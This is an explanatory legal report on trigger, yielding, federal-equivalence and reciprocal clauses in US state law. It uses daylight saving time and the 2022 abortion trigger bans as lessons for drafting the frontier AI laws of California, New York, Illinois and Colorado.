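# Conditional and trigger-based state laws for regulating AI

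## What a trigger clause is, and why states might use one for AI

A trigger clause is a provision that makes a law, or part of it, take effect, change or lapse when a stated future event, called the trigger event, occurs. American states have written such clauses into laws on abortion, Medicaid and daylight saving time. A legislature can use one to regulate artificial intelligence by passing a law now with duties that begin only if, for example, Congress acts or an AI model reaches a stated level of ability. Such a law is dormant until the trigger event occurs.

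One of the shortest examples, the Florida Legislature's *Sunshine Protection Act* (2018), is a single sentence apart from its title and date. If Congress amends 15 U.S.C. 260a, the federal provision on daylight saving time, to let states keep daylight saving time all year, "it is the intent of the Legislature" that Florida will do so. The act is conditional because federal law does not currently allow this. According to the staff summary in the Florida Senate's *HB 1013* (2018), a state may stay on standard time permanently, but a state that moves its clocks forward in March has to move them back in the fall.

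A full trigger clause has four parts: the event, a finding that the event has occurred, a delay, and an effect. Florida's drafters defined the event precisely by naming the section of the United States Code that must be amended and what the amendment must do, so anyone can look up whether it has happened.

Many trigger laws require a certification, which is a formal finding by a named official that the trigger event has occurred. *What Triggers the 'Trigger Laws' That Could Ban Abortion?* (Cahn, 2022) compared the thirteen states that then had abortion bans waiting on the Supreme Court, and found them split almost evenly between those that required certification and those whose bans would take effect without it. Florida's clause doesn't require certification and probably doesn't need to, since an amendment to one numbered section is hard to miss. Certification is more useful when a clause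 depends on Congress passing a law "substantially similar" to the state's own, because a regulator and a company could read the same federal act and disagree about whether it qualifies.

Florida's act has no delay either. A workplace-safety bill in the Oregon Legislature (2025) would become operative on a fixed date or sixty days after the US Secretary of Labor approves a change to the state's safety plan. Companies need a delay like this if they have to write a safety plan or hire an auditor.

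The effect is the weakest part of the Florida text, because the legislature declared an intent instead of ordering the change. Florida Senate staff warned that lawmakers might have to act again even after Congress did, reasoning that one legislature cannot bind the next. That reason is not very convincing, since a trigger law, like any statute, stays in force until a later legislature repeals it. But the warning is sound, because a court could read a statement of intent as a promise to legislate later. *Resisting Federal Preemption* (LeClercq, 2025), a law review article on how states push back against federal law, quotes Alabama's firmer wording, under which the state "shall adopt" permanent daylight saving time once Congress allows it.

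### Enactment, effective date and operative date

People often blur three separate dates when they say that a trigger makes a law "take effect". A law is enacted when the lawmaking process is complete, usually when the governor signs it. It joins the statute book on its effective date, and people have to obey it from its operative date. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2018) records that the governor approved the daylight saving act on March 23, 2018, and that the act became effective on July 1 of that year. It will become operative only if and when Congress makes the amendment.

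Legislatures have more freedom over a law's operative date than over its effective date. California's constitution fixes the effective date, ordinarily January 1 of the year after enactment, but the legislature can choose the operative date, according to a 2012 appellate decision quoted in Capitol Weekly's *Effective versus operative dates of statutes*. The Oregon Legislative Fiscal Office's *Guide to Reading a Legislative Measure* adds that an operative date can delay one part of a bill while the whole bill takes effect on time. It advises readers to distinguish what the state may do once the bill takes effect from what it may do only after the operative date.

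A contingent operative date lets a legislature hold back an AI law's duties on developers until the trigger event, while allowing an agency to write rules, hire staff and design forms from the effective date. *When We Have to Wait on IT for New Statutes* (Micheli 2024) distinguishes a delayed or contingent operative date from a "contingent enactment" clause, which makes the whole statute depend on some other action. If a drafter uses contingent enactment, the agency may have no power to prepare before that action occurs.

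### Four types of clause

An activating trigger puts state duties into effect when a specified event occurs. In Florida's clause, that event is a federal amendment. An AI law could instead use a capability threshold, which is a level of measured ability in a model at which legal duties begin. For example, a state might require outside testing only once some model can carry out a specified kind of cyberattack without help. Alternatively, the law could use a compute threshold, which is a set number of operations used to train a model.

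The opposite kind, a yielding trigger, switches state duties off. Under a 2013 law that Cahn describes, Illinois would leave the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, if the federal share of the cost fell below 90 percent. Illinois was protecting its budget, while the usual purpose in AI law is to avoid duplication by ending the state's reporting duty when a federal reporting duty covers the same matters.

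A federal-equivalence clause keeps a state duty in force but lets a company satisfy it by complying with a designated federal rule. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI developers, does this for reports of serious safety incidents. A company that ignores the federal rule has no defense under the state law, whereas a yielding trigger would have left the state with nothing to enforce. The difficulty comes when the federal government later rewrites its rule. If the state clause automatically applies to the new version, it is a form of dynamic incorporation, in which a state law adopts another government's rules as they may later be amended.

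The remaining type, the reciprocal clause, delays a state's law until a stated number or list of other states pass the same law. States have used it for more than a century. LeClercq cites a New Jersey act to protect sturgeon in the Delaware River, which was to take effect only after Delaware and Pennsylvania had passed similar acts. A 2023 Connecticut bill would have dropped daylight saving time once Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island did so. Colorado's 2022 law combines two types, since it depends on action by both Congress and at least four other states in the Mountain time zone. LeClercq calls a reciprocal clause a "conditional clause" and uses "trigger clause" only for a provision that depends on Congress, so the terms may differ in other work on trigger laws.

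### Three constitutional rules

Preemption is the displacement of state law by valid federal law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides it into express and implied forms. Express preemption comes from the words of a federal statute or regulation, like the sentence in the federal time statute that overrides state laws on clock changes. Implied preemption can be field or conflict preemption. Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that there is no room for state rules on the subject. Conflict preemption occurs when nobody can comply with both laws, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. An express clause does not rule out the implied forms, so a state AI law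 that a federal act does not expressly preempt could still be preempted as an obstacle to the act's goals.

The nondelegation doctrine is the constitutional rule that a legislature may not hand its lawmaking power to someone else. The limits on a state legislature come mostly from its own state constitution, and some states apply them more strictly than others. Trigger clauses can be challenged under this doctrine because someone outside the legislature, whether Congress, an agency or a testing body, takes the action that puts the law into effect. The usual answer is that the legislature has already made the law and the outsider only supplies a fact. That answer works well for Florida's clause. It works less well where an official has to judge whether AI has become "dangerous", and it is weakest for dynamic incorporation, where another government may write the future content of the state's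 law.

Under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress may not order states to pass, keep or enforce laws. Congress could pass an AI statute that overrides the duties California imposes on developers, but it could not order California's legislature to repeal them or California's officials to enforce the federal replacement. A state can therefore keep a dormant law on its books, but the rule does not prevent preemption once the state tries to apply that law to a company.

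### AI law in December 2026

No federal statute covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, but several states have filled part of the gap. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that California and New York passed laws in 2025 requiring developers of large advanced models to have protocols against catastrophes such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack, and that Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously in 2026 to add an independent audit. The Trump administration opposes many such laws. Its measures include an executive order of December 2025, a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, but none of these is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and xAI,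 Elon Musk's AI company, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act with a lighter one based on notices.

Congress has been hard to predict on AI. In July 2025 the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict states from regulating AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By mid-September eleven AI bills had come out of committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early December *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious frontier AI bills, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. By then, a state bill drafted to fit the federal law that seemed likely in June would have been based on the wrong assumption.

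### Why a state might want one

The most obvious reason to use a trigger clause is to have a law ready when the event happens. Some legislatures meet for only part of the year, and Texas holds a regular session only every other year, so a state that starts drafting after the event may lose many months. A trigger removes that wait, but it doesn't prepare anyone to carry out the law. Cahn reports that when journalists asked officials in the thirteen states with abortion trigger laws for their implementation plans, only one agency in one state produced written plans. The legislatures had decided what would become illegal, but hardly anyone had worked out what the police or hospitals should do once the laws took effect.

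A dormant law also avoids a present conflict with federal law. LeClercq argues that such laws do not violate the Supremacy Clause, because they have no legal force until Congress has removed the obstacle, and cites a 2008 article by Matthew Berns for the related point that nobody can challenge their substance in court before the trigger event. Avoiding that conflict was the whole appeal for daylight saving time and abortion, since the states could not lawfully do what they wanted. But no federal statute now stops a state from putting duties on frontier AI developers, so a state that waits gives up protection it could have today. In return, it mainly gets a lower risk of executive branch action and company lawsuits, since a developer with no present duty has little to sue over. A dormant law could still put federal broadband money at risk, because the December 2025 order threatens that funding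 for states with "onerous" AI laws, and a state could have such a law on its books without enforcing it.

A trigger clause can also make an AI law look cheap on the day it passes, which may win votes from members who would balk at an immediate burden on industry. The Florida House of Representatives analysis found that the daylight saving act would cost the state, local governments and private business nothing. But that act cost nothing because it required nobody to prepare. If an AI agency is to be ready when the trigger event occurs, it needs engineers and a budget beforehand, which reduces the saving.

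The last reason is to put pressure on Congress. By LeClercq's count, eighteen states have adopted laws or resolutions for permanent daylight saving time that depend on federal permission. Senator Patty Murray of Washington, who co-sponsored the federal bill, was partly motivated by her own state's law and listed other states' measures on the Senate floor. The Senate passed the bill in March 2022, but the House did not. This is decent evidence that members of Congress notice trigger laws, but weaker evidence that the laws change votes. Daylight saving time is also an unusually favorable case, because neighboring states gain by matching one another. With AI, the pressure would more likely come through industry, because developers who face several different dormant laws have a reason to ask Congress for one rule.

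### Two doubts

One doubt is whether trigger clauses are legal. The main concern is nondelegation, and preemption becomes a risk again once the duties take effect. Reciprocal clauses carry a further risk because some scholars think that laws linked in this way amount to compacts between states, which the Constitution forbids without the consent of Congress. LeClercq replies that a reciprocal clause is safer when the same law also waits for Congress to act. That may be right, but it is little help to states that want a common AI rule because Congress has not acted.

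The other doubt is whether a law written in advance will fit the event that triggers it. Cahn noted, before the Supreme Court ruled on abortion, that a less explicit opinion than the leaked draft could have left it unclear whether the state triggers had been met. A federal AI statute could create more kinds of mismatch, because it might cover incident reports but not testing, apply to fewer companies than the state's law does, or take effect late. Most measures in one of the bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would not begin for eighteen months, so a state law that lapsed on the day the president signed that bill would leave developers under neither set of rules during that time.

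## How existing state AI laws depend on later events

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI developers that includes a federal-equivalence clause. None of these laws has an activating trigger that imposes new duties on developers when Congress acts or when models reach a capability threshold set by the state. They do contain smaller conditions. For example, one section depends on funding, and an audit duty starts once a company passes a certain size. Colorado's broader 2024 AI law had a fixed effective date, but the state repealed it before it took effect.

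### California's federal-equivalence clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer must publish a report on each new model it releases. It must also report any "critical safety incident", such as death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days of discovering it. Large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

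The federal-equivalence clause, in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13, can operate only after the federal government issues a law, regulation or guidance document with standards for incident reporting that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services may then adopt a regulation designating that document. If a developer declares to the office that it intends to follow the designated federal standard, California then treats it as compliant to the extent that it meets that standard. This lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation.

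The law uses the word "may," so the office does not have to designate any federal rule, and a company cannot count on relief from the state duty on the day a federal rule appears. Each developer can also choose whether to use this route, so one company could report its incidents to the federal government while a competitor reports the same kind of incident to California.

A developer that chooses the federal route and then breaches the federal standard violates California law, even if the standard is a guidance document, which does not normally bind anyone. It is less clear whether the breach carries a penalty. The penalty section allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report an incident "as required by Section 22757.13", but it does not mention breach of a designated federal standard. For example, if a company skipped a follow-up report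 that a federal rule required thirty days after an incident, but California's own law did not, the attorney general would have to argue that the omission counted as a failure to report under the California section. A drafter can avoid this problem by adding breach of the designated standard to the list of violations that carry a penalty.

The law has a similar gap when a federal rule gets weaker. The office "shall revoke" a designation once the federal document no longer qualifies, but the law sets no deadline and assigns no one to check. Until the office acts, a developer can apparently still comply with California's law by meeting the weaker rule. It would be safer if designations expired after a year or two unless the office renewed them. The text also leaves open whether a designation covers later versions of the federal document, which raises the nondelegation questions discussed below.

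### Why the clause covers only incident reports

A developer on the federal route complies "with this section", which covers reporting critical safety incidents. A separate section, 22757.12, contains the duties to publish a framework, report on new models and summarize internal risks, as well as the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The whistleblower protections are in the Labor Code. Developers must meet the requirements in 22757.12 and the Labor Code whatever federal rules exist.

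The federal safe harbors in the California and New York laws cover only incident reporting, but some summaries omit that limit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, describes a federal safe harbor in those two laws and the Illinois law without mentioning it. A company that relied on that description could stop publishing its framework and face a penalty. A legislator might conclude that California had agreed to defer to federal regulation of frontier AI in general, when it has only offered to accept a substitute for one kind of report.

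California could also lose information, because a federal rule can qualify even if it does not require developers to send anything to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that under the state's own system, the attorney general or the emergency office can share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor and the federal government. SB 53 has no provision for California to receive reports that developers file with the federal government. The emergency office must publish an annual summary of incidents starting in January 2027, and that summary could omit incidents at every company that had chosen to follow the federal rule instead.

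### Other conditions in SB 53

SB 53 deals with outdated definitions through an annual review. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions that contain the 10^26-operation and $500 million figures. The department must follow any definition in federal law that fits the act's purposes. It must also consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this. The department sends its recommendations to the Legislature, and the figures change only if lawmakers pass another bill.

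*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law "lacks updateability" for this reason and argues that a federal law should let agencies set standards themselves. The paper describes the review correctly. Whether the review's design is a defect depends on how much one trusts the Legislature to act on a report, since the same design leaves the decision to elected lawmakers and protects it from a nondelegation challenge.

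The Legislature wrote in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". It left that legislation to a future session, though it could have included a trigger clause specifying what evidence would extend the law to those companies. Such a clause would have been useful because training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

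The clearest activating trigger in SB 53 applies to the state government. One section sets up a fourteen-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but it becomes operative "only upon an appropriation in a budget act, or other measure". The California Governor's Office (2025) said at the signing that the law "establishes" the consortium, which made it sound more certain than it was. An appropriation is as easy to verify as the federal amendment that triggers Florida's daylight saving act.

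The main deadline in the CalCompute section works less well because it is a fixed date. The consortium's report is due by January 1, 2027, regardless of when the Legislature funds the project. If funding came in 2028, the section would become operative after the deadline had passed. A drafter can prevent this by counting the deadline from the trigger event, for example by requiring the report within twelve months of the appropriation.

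SB 53 also does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This clause does very little, because preempted state law has no force anyway. A true yielding trigger would switch off a state duty even where Congress had left the state free to keep it. The clause may still help by confirming that the Legislature wants the rest of the act to survive if a court strikes down one part, though the act has a separate severability clause for that purpose.

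Under a neighboring clause, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. If a defense agency's contract prohibited a company from disclosing an incident that California requires it to report, the contract would prevail, even if a court would not otherwise have found preemption. An agency and a company could therefore set aside a small part of the state's law by agreement, without a vote in Congress or certification by California. The word "strictly" limits the risk, but a state copying this clause should consider requiring companies to notify it when they rely on such a contract.

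### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally quite different from California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless lawmakers replaced its whole text with California's. She and its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a version that used much of California's text but kept several New York provisions. Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025 and the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

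Sources disagree about when the act takes effect, but the best-supported date is January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the amendments, replaces "on the ninetieth day" with that date. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, a copy of one section of the act as it stands in the state code, gives the same date. PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, an entry in an online bill tracker, still gives the original rule of ninety days after the act became law.

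New York's federal-equivalence clause follows California's almost word for word, but it fixes one problem by requiring a developer that reports under a designated federal rule to send New York copies of its incident reports when it sends them to federal authorities. The state therefore learns about incidents without requiring the company to write a second report. The New York text is also more precise about scope, because it treats the developer as compliant with "subdivision three", which contains only the duty to report incidents.

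The two states could still reach different conclusions about the same federal rule. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, while California allows fifteen days. A federal rule with a ten-day deadline would be stricter than California's, but New York's office might well decide that ten days is not substantially equivalent to three. A developer could then use the federal route in California but not in New York, which would defeat much of the route's purpose.

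Under New York's act, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act. It may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they would improve safety and transparency. California's emergency office has no comparable power. New York's provision is an ordinary grant of rulemaking power rather than a trigger clause, because the act specifies no event that must happen first.

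A later bill in the New York State Senate would have the office write regulations for frontier models and update them every year to reflect technical advances, safety incidents and gaps in the existing rules. The bill would take effect thirty days after becoming law or when the RAISE Act takes effect, whichever is later. This trigger only controls the order in which the two statutes take effect, and the annual updates would again depend on officials' judgment.

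### The Illinois audit law

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor begin a year later.

The Illinois act's federal-equivalence clause is much broader than the other two, because a developer that follows a designated federal rule counts as compliant with the whole act. But the federal rule has to match more of the state's law. It must cover incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act, and require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's.

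| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Agency's power to designate a federal rule | May designate, by regulation | May designate, by regulation | Must designate, on its website |
| What the federal rule must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, treatment of catastrophic risk, and audits |
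| State duties the federal route can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |
| Must the developer copy federal reports to the state? | No | Yes | No |
| If the federal rule no longer qualifies | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must revoke the designation | Agency must update its guidance |
| Sunset clause | None | None | None |

This arrangement is reasonable for a state that would accept serious federal regulation in place of its own, but the Illinois text has some problems. It says the state's emergency management agency "shall designate" one or more federal documents that meet all the conditions. Without a federal statute on frontier AI, the agency can do this only if a federal regulation or guidance document requires suitable audits. The wording "shall designate any federal law that meets these conditions" would have avoided ordering the agency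 to do something it may be unable to do.

The exemption may also be broader than lawmakers intended. "This Act" includes the annual disclosure statement, the fees that fund the agency's work, and the anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns. A federal rule could meet every condition without providing any of these. A court might read "to the extent that" to excuse only the duties that the federal rule covers, but lawmakers could have written that limit into the text.

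A developer's compliance through the federal route is harder to end in Illinois than in California. In California, it ends if the office revokes the designation. The matching sentence in Illinois mentions only the developer's own withdrawal. If the federal rule no longer qualifies, the Illinois agency must post "updated guidance documents" on its website. That probably removes the designation, and a developer can hardly comply with a "designated" rule that is no longer on the list. Even so, a company that had built its compliance program around the federal rule could argue for keeping its protection.

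The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or ninety days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company with a frontier model that first earns more than $500 million in 2028 would become a large developer on January 1, 2029, and its audit duty would begin around April 1. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to an activating trigger for developers, with a definite event, a delay and an effect. However, the event is a change in one company's size, which isn't evidence that AI has become more dangerous.

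A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly contains a different kind of equivalence clause. A developer with a suitable safety protocol would satisfy one of the bill's duties by agreeing to follow the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, or by making a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. The European option would give companies a way to comply that does not depend on Congress, but it would let EU officials determine part of what Illinois accepts as compliance.

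The three states passed similar laws without a reciprocal clause. Dougherty (2026), reporting for Capitol News Illinois, cites lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine considers their laws a de facto national standard. If California had delayed its law until two other states had acted, it would have had no frontier law in force until mid-2026 at the earliest. Copying gave the states most of the uniformity a reciprocal clause is supposed to provide, though the differences in the table remain.

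### Capability thresholds written by the companies

The three laws set no capability thresholds themselves but require large developers to write their own. Under SB 53, a company must describe in its framework how it defines and assesses thresholds for deciding whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and what protections it applies as a result. The company must comply with its published framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. New York and Illinois have nearly identical provisions.

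In effect, a company can write its own trigger clause. If it commits in its framework to stronger security once a model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, the state can enforce that commitment when a model reaches that level. But the company chooses the threshold, tests its own model and decides what the result means. It can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days, so it can raise an inconvenient threshold before a model reaches it. Illinois's auditors will check whether a company complied with the act, including by following its own framework, but the act does not require them to judge whether the thresholds are appropriate.

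A state could turn this into a true activating trigger by writing the threshold into the statute and naming someone other than the developer to certify that a model has reached it. None of the three legislatures did so. They may have doubted that they could define a capability precisely enough, or preferred to see what thresholds the companies chose first.

### Colorado's fixed date

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 had an effective date but no trigger clause. The law would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024 (Xikis, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law*, 2026). It was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but lawmakers could not agree on amendments and moved the date to June 30 (McDermott, *Colorado AI law in flux*, 2026).

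xAI sued on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the new effective date, and the Justice Department filed a complaint on April 24. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the claims rested on the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, not on any federal AI statute. A trigger clause that waited for Congress to permit state AI laws would not have resolved them.

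On April 27 a magistrate judge issued an order that McDermott describes as blocking enforcement. The order rested on an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general, not on a finding that the law was unconstitutional. xAI would wait to file its full motion for a preliminary injunction until Colorado finished writing rules under the 2024 law or its replacement. The attorney general would not enforce the 2024 law until fourteen days after the court ruled on that motion.

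Colorado thus ended up with something like an activating trigger, with an event and a delay, but the parties to a lawsuit wrote it rather than the legislature. It was also incomplete, because it postponed enforcement without changing the law's effective date. If the legislature had done nothing more, companies would have had legal duties from June 30 without knowing when the state might start enforcing them.

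On May 1, lawmakers introduced Senate Bill 26-189 to replace the law, and Polis signed it on May 14. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and mainly requires companies to tell people when automated systems help make important decisions about them. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the replacement, called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). EPIC notes that the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

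The replacement also takes effect on a fixed date, January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general must finish the implementing rules by the same day, so companies could have almost no time to read the final rules before they have to follow them.

The US Chamber of Commerce objected to this schedule. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the Chamber that duties under the rules should begin no earlier than twelve months after the state publishes the final rules. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, and Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement does not bind future enforcement. The Chamber has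 an interest in delay, but it is right that companies need to see the rules before they can build systems to comply with them.

The Chamber's proposal would make publication of the final rules a trigger event. An attorney general who disliked the law or lacked staff could then postpone it indefinitely by never finishing the rules. A legislature can guard against this by making duties begin a set number of months after publication, or on a fixed date if the rules are still unfinished by then.

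Colorado's fixed date had the advantage of giving lawmakers a reason to settle a two-year argument in less than two weeks as June 30 approached. A dormant law with no date might not have drawn a lawsuit that spring, but its problems might also have gone unresolved until the trigger event occurred.

Colorado also provides some evidence that a dormant AI law can draw federal opposition even though it has no effect yet. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the state's 2024 law as "never implemented". Yet in July 2026, two months after the law was repealed, a Trump administration proposal aimed at state AI laws still singled it out (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

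## Writing a trigger based on federal action: lessons from the abortion laws of 2022

On June 24, 2022, the US Supreme Court decided *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* and overruled *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had prevented states from banning abortion. Thirteen states had already passed bans designed to take effect if *Roe* was overruled. The decision was the largest test so far of trigger clauses that depend on federal action.

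*Dobbs* was an easy test for trigger laws because the Court overruled *Roe* by name. Even so, a North Dakota judge found that the state's attorney general had acted too early, Louisiana's bans went in and out of force for weeks, and two Texas abortion bans took effect two months apart. Federal action on AI will probably be harder to interpret than *Dobbs*, so a state AI law needs a more carefully written trigger clause than most of these states used.

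### How the thirteen clauses worked

Six of the thirteen states wrote automatic triggers, three with immediate effect and three with a thirty-day delay. The other seven required certification, followed in three of them by a delay.

| State | What the clause required | Certified in 2022 | Took effect in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Automatic | Not required | June 24 |
| Louisiana | Automatic | Not required | June 24 |
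| South Dakota | Automatic | Not required | June 24 |
| Idaho | 30 days after the judgment | Not required | August 25 |
| Tennessee | 30 days after the judgment | Not required | August 25 |
| Texas | 30 days after the judgment | Not required | August 25 |
| Arkansas | Attorney general | June 24 | June 24 |
| Missouri | Attorney general, governor or both houses of the legislature | June 24 | June 24 |
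| Oklahoma | Attorney general | June 24 | June 24 |
| Utah | The legislature's general counsel | June 24 | June 24 |
| Mississippi | Attorney general, then 10 days | June 27 | July 7 |
| Wyoming | Governor, on the attorney general's advice, then 5 days | July 22 | July 27 |
| North Dakota | Attorney general, then 30 days | June 28, and again on July 27 | Never |

Most of the certification dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *State Laws Restricting or Prohibiting Abortion* (2026), and Missouri's comes from the parenting website Fatherly. The effective dates for Mississippi and Wyoming are the certification dates plus the statutory delay. The Associated Press' *Three more GOP-led states enact abortion 'trigger laws'* reported the August date for Idaho, Tennessee and Texas.

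A single court decision therefore produced starting dates up to two months apart, and even reporters who specialized in the subject had trouble following them. The news outlet The 19th reported in July that ten states required certification, but three of them, Idaho, Tennessee and Texas, did not. The public broadcaster KQED correctly reported seven.

Judges soon blocked several of the bans for reasons unrelated to timing. According to The Washington Times (2022), a judge blocked Utah's ban on June 27. The suit relied partly on the state constitution. Kentucky's ban faced a nondelegation challenge, discussed below with similar cases. By September 2026, four of the thirteen trigger bans were no longer in effect. North Dakota and Wyoming had repealed theirs, Oklahoma's supreme court had held that state's ban void, and Missouri's voters had amended their constitution. A law that waits for federal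 permission can still violate the state's own constitution, so a drafter of an AI law should check that constitution before the law passes.

### North Dakota: certifying too early

North Dakota's ban was to take effect thirty days after the attorney general certified "the issuance of the judgment" in a Supreme Court decision that restored states' authority to prohibit abortion. Attorney General Drew Wrigley sent his certification on June 28, four days after the Court released its opinion, and gave July 28 as the effective date.

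The state's only abortion clinic, the Red River Women's Clinic, sued, arguing that the Court had not yet issued its judgment. According to its *Complaint* (2022), the Court releases its opinion and its clerk enters the judgment on the docket on the same day. The Court then normally waits at least twenty-five days before issuing the formal judgment to the lower court, so that the losing side can ask for a rehearing. The clinic cited two other cases from 2022 in which the wait was thirty-two days. The wait in *Dobbs* was also thirty-two days, ending on July 26.

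On July 27, Judge Bruce Romanick ruled that Wrigley had "prematurely attempted to execute" the trigger (Kolpack, 2022, *Judge puts North Dakota abortion trigger law on hold*). He reasoned that the Supreme Court could still change its decision during the rehearing period, even though it rarely does so (The Hill, *Judge blocks North Dakota's trigger abortion ban*). Wrigley certified again the same day, which moved the ban's starting date to August 26.

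Wrigley's mistake delayed the ban's start date by only one day, since a correct certification on July 26 would have set it for August 25. But on August 25 Romanick blocked the ban again while the clinic's claim under the state constitution went forward. The state supreme court left that order in place in March 2023, and the legislature replaced the ban a month later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Access Independent Health Services, Inc. v. Wrigley*, so the trigger ban never took effect.

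The attorney general's reading had some basis, because the clerk does enter a judgment on the day of the opinion. His lawyers, Sagsveen and Titus (2022), kept using it in *Petitioner Drew H. Wrigley's Brief in Support of Petition for Supervisory Writ*, where they wrote that he had first certified after the Court "issued its judgment". The legislature had amended the clause in 2019 to simplify certification, and could have prevented the dispute by adding a few words, such as "issues its certified judgment to the lower court".

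### Texas: two laws on two clocks

Texas also counted the days until its ban from the Court's judgment, but its attorney general waited for the judgment before announcing a date. The Texas Attorney General's *Updated Advisory on Texas Law upon Reversal of Roe v. Wade* (2022), published the day after the Court issued the judgment, announced that the ban would begin on August 25. The Texas Tribune's *New Texas law increasing penalties for abortion providers goes into effect* (2022) reported no known lawsuit to stop the trigger law.

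Older statutes caused the difficulty. Texas had never repealed its pre-*Roe* abortion ban, and the attorney general argued that local prosecutors could enforce it as soon as *Roe* fell. The opinion therefore revived one ban in June, while the judgment started the thirty-day count for another with heavier penalties.

Clinics sued on June 27 so that they could keep providing abortions before six weeks of pregnancy until the trigger ban took effect, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Whole Woman's Health v. Paxton (Texas)*. A district judge blocked the old ban the next day. On July 1 the Supreme Court of Texas (2022) suspended that order, but only as it applied to the state officials who had requested the suspension. According to the Texas Tribune, this allowed civil enforcement of the old ban while the case continued. The trigger law's thirty-day delay did little to help clinics,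 because they already risked penalties under the old ban.

A state could repeat this problem with AI if it kept a reporting law in force and passed a stricter audit law that would take effect after a federal event. The audit law should specify whether the existing duties continue, change or end when the new ones start. Florida's legislature dealt with this in a 2023 abortion law by making the same event end one limit and start another. The Florida Supreme Court held on April 1, 2024, that the state constitution does not protect abortion. That decision triggered the repeal of a fifteen-week limit and allowed a six-week limit to begin on May 1.

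### Louisiana: overlapping bans and no certifier

Of the three states, Louisiana named its triggering event most precisely. Its clauses listed a decision overruling *Roe* "in whole or in part", and an act passed six days before *Dobbs* was decided added that case by its docket number. The clinic and medical students who sued complained that nobody could tell which ban was in effect. *Louisiana abortion 'trigger' ban again blocked by judge* (Cline, 2022) reports that they did not deny that the state could now ban abortion.

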